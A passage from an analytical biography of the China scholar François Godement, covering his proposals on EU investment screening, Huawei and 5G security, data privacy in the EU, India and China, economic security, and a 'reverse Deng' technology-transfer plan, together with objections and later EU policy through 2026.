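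Xi's praise for Chongqing was a poor guide to what he would do. The city's leader, Bo Xilai, fell in 2012 and received a life sentence the following year, after Xi had taken power. Guangdong's leader, Wang Yang, later joined the Party's top body. Xi may have praised Chongqing out of caution, or he may have changed his mind, and published texts alone could not show which.

Godement and Vasselier used Chinese sources in the same way in 2017, sometimes with better results. They found a Chinese Academy of Social Sciences study on alleged corruption involving Macedonia's prime minister and Chinese road builders. Its author advised Beijing to release the results of its own enquiry and cooperate with the EU. This was useful evidence that some Chinese experts thought following European rules was in China's interest.

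### Objections and replies

Many governments did not want a firmer common policy, and those that needed money had the most practical reasons. An eastern European official told Godement and his co-authors in 2011 that access to Chinese public contracts did not matter because companies from the official's country could not compete for them. An official from a Mediterranean state asked what Germany and Europe had done for that country lately. Greece's prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, argued in 2017 that Europe had punished Greece while China took the risk of investing there.

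Godement accepted that Chinese offers gave weak countries more bargaining power inside the EU. He replied that Europeans needed more solidarity, and that governments should distinguish investment, where the Chinese company bears the risk, from loans, where the European taxpayer does. The distinction is useful, but he did not say who would pay for the solidarity. A common policy that opened China's market would also have mostly helped the countries with more to sell there.

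The free-trading countries and much of German industry worried instead that controls on investment would become protectionism. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) leaned towards keeping access open. Godement and Vasselier answered that China banned foreign investment in 11 sectors and restricted it in others, and that many German firms in China already felt the imbalance. Godement acknowledged the benefits of openness, and in 2011 he and his co-authors had said that cheaper infrastructure would be welcome if the competition was fair. His programme also organised a conference with the BDI in June 2017, and the title of a recording from that day is a question about whether Europe should screen foreign investments.

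Some supporters of engagement still expected trade to change China. A report to the European Parliament in January 2009 described "change through trade" as a way to help China become open and democratic, though it also noted that China had made no significant progress on human rights. Fox and Godement thought this overestimated Europe's influence, but they did not want to contain China and said the EU had no choice but to engage it.

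A group led by the Chinese political scientist Chen Zhimin argued that better relations with individual member states would help relations with the EU as a whole. Godement and his co-authors replied in 2011 that this did not seem to be happening. China's prime minister had also rejected the 2009 audit's conclusion that Europe mattered little to Beijing. Godement and Vasselier pointed out that China had cancelled its 2008 summit with the EU over the Dalai Lama, and that the two sides' yearly economic dialogue did not take place in 2011, 2012 or 2014.

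### From proposal to EU investment screening

Of Godement's proposals, investment screening comes closest to later EU policy. The 2009 audit did not include it. *The Scramble for Europe* proposed a supervisory body to examine buyers in defence, critical technologies, media and education, with a wider enquiry into any investment above $1 billion. Two European commissioners, Michel Barnier and Antonio Tajani, had already signed a joint letter on regulating Chinese investment by February 2011, five months before the brief appeared.

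Little came of either proposal until Chinese companies bought a series of German high-tech firms in 2016, including the robot maker Kuka. France, Germany and Italy then sent the Commission two joint letters and an informal paper asking for action. Emmanuel Macron presented the idea to EU leaders in June 2017. Tsipras and Portugal's António Costa opposed it, but the Commission proposed a law that September. *China at the Gates*, published in December, supported a plan already under way.

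The Commission's plan was milder than the 2011 proposal. Member states would have to share information about foreign investments, and the Commission could give an opinion, but each government would still decide for itself. Godement and Vasselier saw this as a compromise that depended on peer pressure, and they doubted that Brussels had enough staff to identify sensitive technologies or trace hidden owners. Negotiators reached a political agreement in November 2018, and Godement welcomed its "unprecedented speed" in a commentary for ECFR. The regulation took full effect in October 2020.

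In 2011 Godement and his co-authors also addressed public contracts, suggesting that the EU deny subsidies to projects that used companies from closed markets. The EU was already considering a law on reciprocal access to public contracts, and it adopted one in 2022. The similarities between his proposals and EU policy show that Godement was working on questions officials also took seriously, but not that he changed their minds. One Brussels official with a long record of fighting barriers to investment told him and Vasselier that China's conduct, and Russia's even more, had been convincing.

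### The Carnegie fellowship

Godement's post at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington was nonresident, so he could hold it alongside his work in Paris. He probably joined between July 2011, when his biography did not mention Carnegie, and about 2015, when his Asan Plenum biography listed him as a nonresident senior associate. Carnegie later used the title nonresident senior fellow.

His research at Carnegie covered debates about China's foreign policy and Europe-China relations, so it overlapped closely with his ECFR work. Godement (2017) published the summary of *China at the Gates* through Carnegie on 1 December 2017. He kept the fellowship for about six years after leaving ECFR. On his Bluesky profile, Godement (2025) gives February 2025 as the fellowship's end date, and Carnegie now lists him as a former fellow.

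## Institut Montaigne and the move into technology policy

Godement was a consultant for Institut Montaigne while he still ran ECFR's Asia and China programme, according to an undated biography on Aspenia Online. He later became the institute's senior advisor for Asia, a title he still held in June 2022. His present title also covers America. His 2026 articles for the institute include pieces on a purge in the Chinese army, a visit by the German chancellor Friedrich Merz and, published in May, the upcoming meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing.

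Godement continued to work closely with Mathieu Duchâtel, who had worked for Asia Centre and then as his deputy at ECFR, and who took over the institute's Asia programme in January 2019. That March the institute started *China Trends*, a series based on Chinese-language sources, much like *China Analysis*. The first issue covered China and reform of the World Trade Organization, and the 25th came out in March 2026.

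According to Institut Montaigne's *L'Europe et la 5G* (2019), no contribution to the institute exceeded 1.5% of its annual budget of €4.5 million, or about €67,500. Its supporters that year included Orange, Bouygues, Cisco, Google and Microsoft, all of which had an interest in rules on networks or data. Such small shares of the budget make it unlikely that any one of these companies could direct the research.

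### From trade to technology

Godement seems to have come to technology through trade, judging by the order of his publications. In 2017 he and Abigaël Vasselier linked Chinese takeovers in Europe to Beijing's industrial plans. In early 2019 he wrote about the WTO, the EU-China summit and the American trade war with China. The paper on Huawei followed in May, then an article on American industrial policy in June and a long study of privacy in November. The June article, *America, 5G, and Industrial Policy*, argued that the United States had withdrawn from the 5G market less than it seemed.

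In the Huawei paper, he and Duchâtel complain that Chinese subsidies raise the problem of reciprocity, which had been central to his ECFR work. In the privacy study, he notes that the EU's investment screening law treats a foreign buyer's access to personal data as a possible security risk.

### Huawei and 5G

The Chinese company Huawei is one of the world's largest makers of mobile network equipment. In 2019 European operators were choosing suppliers for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. On 15 May the Trump administration barred Huawei as a supplier in the United States and cut it off from most American technology. The next month Institut Montaigne published *Europe and 5G*, by Godement and Duchâtel, in English. The paper draws partly on anonymous interviews with officials and companies in France and elsewhere in Europe.

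They expected 5G to connect factories, cars and hospitals as well as phones, so an attack on a network could do far more damage than before. An attacker might take control of vehicles or medical equipment, or shut down a factory. They also saw an industrial risk. Europe had created the GSM standard for mobile phones, but it was now losing its lead in setting standards and might come to depend on Chinese and American suppliers.

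Godement and Duchâtel based their case against Huawei more on its ties to the Chinese state than on proof of spying. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, held 1.14% of the capital, while a trade union committee owned 99% of the holding company. Because the Communist Party has authority over all unions in China, they thought this arrangement suggested that the Party indirectly controlled Huawei. The most serious incident was at the African Union in Addis Ababa, where Huawei supplied almost all the IT systems. From 2012 to 2017, those systems sent data to an unknown server in Shanghai every night between midnight and two. Godement and Duchâtel found it inconceivable that Huawei had failed to notice.

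Godement and Duchâtel acknowledged that careless engineering could explain the several hundred vulnerabilities British inspectors had found in Huawei's software. They knew of no public evidence that Huawei had built back doors into its networks for Chinese intelligence. Most documented cases of Chinese industrial espionage, they noted, involved phishing, human error or software flaws, which are risks with any supplier.

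Huawei had already answered accusations of this kind. Ren said he would refuse to spy even if Xi ordered it, and the company cited the privacy protections in China's constitution. It also approved $2 billion to improve its software engineering, but the British inspectors did not count this in its favour because it supplied no details. Godement and Duchâtel rejected the legal defence because the constitution makes an exception for national security and a 2017 law requires Chinese organisations and citizens to help with intelligence work. They added that the sudden disappearance of several business leaders showed how dangerous it could be to refuse the Party.

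Europe could ban Huawei, regulate it or rely more on other suppliers. In an online summary of *Europe and 5G* (2019), Duchâtel, Godement and Lenoir ruled out a total ban as legally unjustified and too hard for a divided EU to carry out. Regulation was also difficult, because each country held its own frequency auctions and set its own security standards. By spring 2019 Huawei had 5G partnerships with 14 European operators. But Europe had strong suppliers of its own in Ericsson and Nokia, which together held 49% of the market for older mobile network equipment, against Huawei's 31%.

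Godement and Duchâtel made four recommendations:

- Treat 5G as critical infrastructure and reduce dependence on outside suppliers.
- Keep Huawei away from risky infrastructure, and never rely on a single supplier.
- Train more security staff, and share good practice within the EU and with the United States.
- Support European manufacturers through research funding, common standards and protection from foreign takeovers.

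They did not define exactly which infrastructure was risky. They thought Huawei was still a useful competitor in some cases, but gave operators no test for identifying those cases. If, as they reasoned, no firm in China can refuse the Party, neither better software nor a clean record would make Huawei safe. That rule is defensible for equipment that hospitals depend on, but it rests on a judgement about China's political system and would apply to any Chinese supplier.

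### EU rules on suppliers in 2026

In *Europeans Struggle to Mitigate 5G Risks*, published in January 2020, Duchâtel and Godement (2020) noted that France had adopted a system of prior authorisation that left officials a great deal of discretion, and that Britain had stopped short of a ban. Britain banned Huawei from its 5G networks that July. The EU had issued a 5G Security Toolbox in January, but it let governments decide how strictly to apply it. In *The spotlight on suppliers*, Charalambous and Michael (2026) trace the Commission's current proposal to that toolbox.

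On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), the original text gave mobile operators up to 36 months from the publication of the EU's list of high-risk suppliers to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of their networks. El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo* (2026) reported a two-year limit on the Parliament's side, while Spain wanted up to four years.

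The Commission also wanted the power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks, and most observers assumed it had China in mind. EU governments have since dropped this proposal for fear of Chinese retaliation, according to a Politico report cited in Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks* (2026). They could still exclude individual companies, including Huawei.

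This fits the 2019 recommendations themselves, which were about one company, better than the argument behind them, because Godement and Duchâtel objected to the Party's power over every Chinese firm. In July, a spokesperson for China's trade promotion body had objected that the measures in the original draft went beyond what security required and were inconsistent with WTO rules, according to Xinhua's *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs* (2026). The spokesperson also asked the EU to remove or revise provisions aimed at particular countries. Kitson reports that when governments dropped the country designation, the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU called it a positive development.

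### Privacy in the EU, India and China

Godement organized *Digital Privacy* (2019), a study of about 170 pages, around a triangle of privacy, economic efficiency and public interest. He took the idea from the Indian judge B. N. Srikrishna, who said in 2018 that a data law must protect citizens and define the state's responsibilities without harming trade and industry.

Companies, like individuals, have confidential data to protect. The public interest includes both security and medical research that may need patients' records. Efficiency often comes from combining data from many fields, which can improve a service but also help a few companies dominate a market. The EU, India and China balance privacy, the public interest and efficiency in different ways.

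| | Main aim of the rules | Companies that dominate | Room left for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Protect individuals while letting data move within the single market | Mostly American | Exemptions for security and for public interests such as health research |
| India | Protect individuals and help local firms to compete | American and Chinese | Broad, vague exemptions, with courts as a check |
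| China | Protect national security and control information | Chinese platforms active in many sectors | Almost unlimited |

He used Alibaba as his example of a Chinese platform. It held data on its users' shopping, payments, travel and taste in music and video, which he thought foreign companies would find hard to match. He illustrated the dangers with Xinjiang, where police used an app to combine data on members of minorities and pick out people for internment. His account of China's social credit system is weaker. He wrote that poor ratings had kept hundreds of thousands of people off trains and planes, but most of those bans came from court blacklists of people who had not paid their debts.

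Godement admired the GDPR and thought it gave Europe real influence because foreign companies need access to the European market. India's draft data protection law borrowed the GDPR's approach to consent and to transfers abroad. The draft also required companies to store some data in India, an idea he traced to China. India withdrew the bill in 2022 and passed a simpler law in 2023 that followed the European model less closely.

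Godement doubted how well the GDPR worked in practice. For most people it meant agreeing to cookies when they first visited a website. It also focused more on how companies collect and process data than on how they use it. A company can combine several anonymous datasets and identify the people in them, and each step may be legal. Godement cites research in which 15 pieces of information were enough to identify 99.98% of Americans. This is a serious problem for the GDPR, which does not cover anonymous data.

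The GDPR often sets the result companies must achieve and lets them choose the technique. Godement understood why, since nobody can predict what future algorithms will extract from old data. But he warned that companies might fail to carry out such a broad duty, or that it might seriously hold back digital business. The most natural response to these objections is to control more closely how companies combine and use data, and to rely less on consent. France had tried something similar in 1978, when it barred decisions based only on automated profiles, though Godement thought those limits had become flimsy.

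Since then the EU has moved towards lighter rules. Godement had expected a new e-Privacy regulation to complement the GDPR, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. In October 2026 the member governments agreed their position on simplifying data protection and privacy law, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

### Data that crosses borders

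In 2019, Godement argued that data flows were too valuable for governments to restrict heavily. These flows had grown 45-fold between 2005 and 2014, and he wrote that they added more to economic growth than trade in goods did. *Cross-border Data Flows* (April 2023), which he wrote with Viviana Zhu, discusses the choice between protecting data and letting it move. In its summary of the paper, Institut Montaigne describes the United States' dominance of the digital world as a challenge for Europe, and China's authoritarian model as a threat.

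Data transfers to the United States were an urgent issue when the paper appeared. The EU lets personal data move freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate, and it had a special arrangement with the United States called the Privacy Shield. The EU's highest court struck down the Privacy Shield in July 2020 because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. Its replacement took effect in July 2023, three months after the paper.

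### Godement on AI

Godement writes about AI mainly in connection with privacy, surveillance, markets and trade. In the 2019 study, he predicted that automated decisions would become common and warned that office workers might face mass unemployment. He also thought that one investor with better AI could exploit a market, and that several investors with competing algorithms could make it chaotic. He overstated the medical evidence of the time when he wrote that AI consistently beat the best human teams at reading lung scans and choosing treatments.

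Godement noted that facial recognition still misidentified some people and missed others, and that the last 10% of accuracy would be the hardest to achieve. But some governments would be satisfied with 90%, especially if they could combine the technology with other predictions. Errors might therefore do little to restrain police who did not have to answer to a court.

He also saw a disadvantage for Europe, because companies that could legally combine more data would become more efficient. Innovation might therefore flourish where the rules were weaker. He wanted Europeans to recognise that other countries had different priorities, but he did not conclude that Europe should copy China.

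Godement's contribution to *How AI Will Transform China*, the tenth issue of *China Trends* (November 2021), is less clear. Institut Montaigne lists it among his publications but does not say who wrote which part. Other issues had several contributors, so its arguments are not necessarily his.

*Beyond Shein* (March 2026) returns to AI, this time as part of a business model. Shein, an online fashion retailer founded in China, opened a shop in the Paris department store BHV in November 2025. The institute's summary describes an integrated Chinese system of AI and mass logistics that is disrupting European retail, and treats the shop as a sign of a wider problem for regulation and economic sovereignty. The subject follows from Godement's earlier interest in Alibaba. In 2019 he was mostly concerned with what such a company knew about its users, but he is now as concerned with the competition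 it creates for European shops.

### Economic security and the United States

In March 2022 Godement and Mikko Huotari, the director of MERICS in Berlin, named economic security, a broader term for these concerns, as a Franco-German priority for China policy. Japan was already preparing a law on the subject, but Godement was early in the European debate. The European Commission published its economic security strategy 15 months later.

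In January 2024 the Commission proposed revising its investment screening law and opened discussions on export controls and European investment abroad. Godement's *Making European Economic Security a Reality* followed in March. He called for quick action and asked how Europe could coordinate its measures and what part international cooperation should play. Coordination was the harder problem because national governments keep control of most security decisions.

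The Trade and Technology Council, one attempt at cooperation with Washington, last met at ministerial level in April 2024, and Trump did not revive it. In May 2025 Godement published a paper on its lessons for Europe's foreign economic policy, "with and without the U.S." He concluded from the council's achievements and limits that Europe needed a more coherent and independent policy and a wider range of partners.

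This was more a change of emphasis than of principle. In 2019 he and Duchâtel had recommended exchanging security practices with "the American ally", but had also warned against a Chinese-American duopoly in telecoms. By September 2025 Godement was writing about the levers the EU could use with the United States.

### The "reverse Deng" proposal

In March 2025 Godement asked whether Europe could do a "reverse Deng" with China. He wanted Chinese manufacturers to make in Europe some of the goods they exported there, and to share their technology with European partners. As Bermingham explained in the *South China Morning Post*, the phrase refers to Deng Xiaoping's support for special economic zones and joint ventures, which brought foreign capital and technology into China from about 1980. It also plays on "reverse Nixon", a theory that Trump was trying to draw Russia away from Beijing.

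Godement (2026) restated the main terms the following January in *Dealing with China Just Became Even More Difficult*. Europeans would hold a majority of each joint venture, and quotas would guarantee work for European employees and suppliers. The Chinese partner would have to transfer its technology and could not simply install "black boxes", equipment that Europeans could use without learning how it worked.

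In the 2009 power audit, he and John Fox had made a similar proposal, suggesting that Europe welcome Chinese investment if China opened its own market. In 2025 he asked instead for technology and jobs in Europe, a change that reflects how far Chinese industry had advanced in fields such as batteries.

The title of the 2026 article suggests that he had grown less confident that Europe could get such terms. A few months earlier, in *Escaping China's Trade and Investment Trap*, Godement (2025) had described Europe as "between a rock and a hard place". Chinese exports were still surging, and Trump had not acted on the tough policy he had declared towards Beijing.

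Others doubt that China would cooperate. In *Fragmented Europe*, Seaman points to Beijing's technological ambitions and its recent controls on investment abroad as signs that it may not allow the transfers Europeans want. This is a strong objection to Godement's plan, because a joint venture without the technology would leave Europe with little more than assembly work. Europe also has less leverage than Deng had. Foreign companies accepted his terms because they wanted cheap labour and access to a closed market, while Chinese companies can already export to Europe. Europe would probably have to restrict some imports to give Chinese companies a reason to accept similar terms.

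EU policy is nevertheless moving in a similar direction. PubAffairs Bruxelles reports that the EU is preparing to require technology transfer as a condition for certain new Chinese factories, and that it reached a political agreement on tighter investment screening in December 2025. Common conditions would make it harder for a Chinese battery maker to play governments off against each other, as Chinese investors did during the euro crisis.
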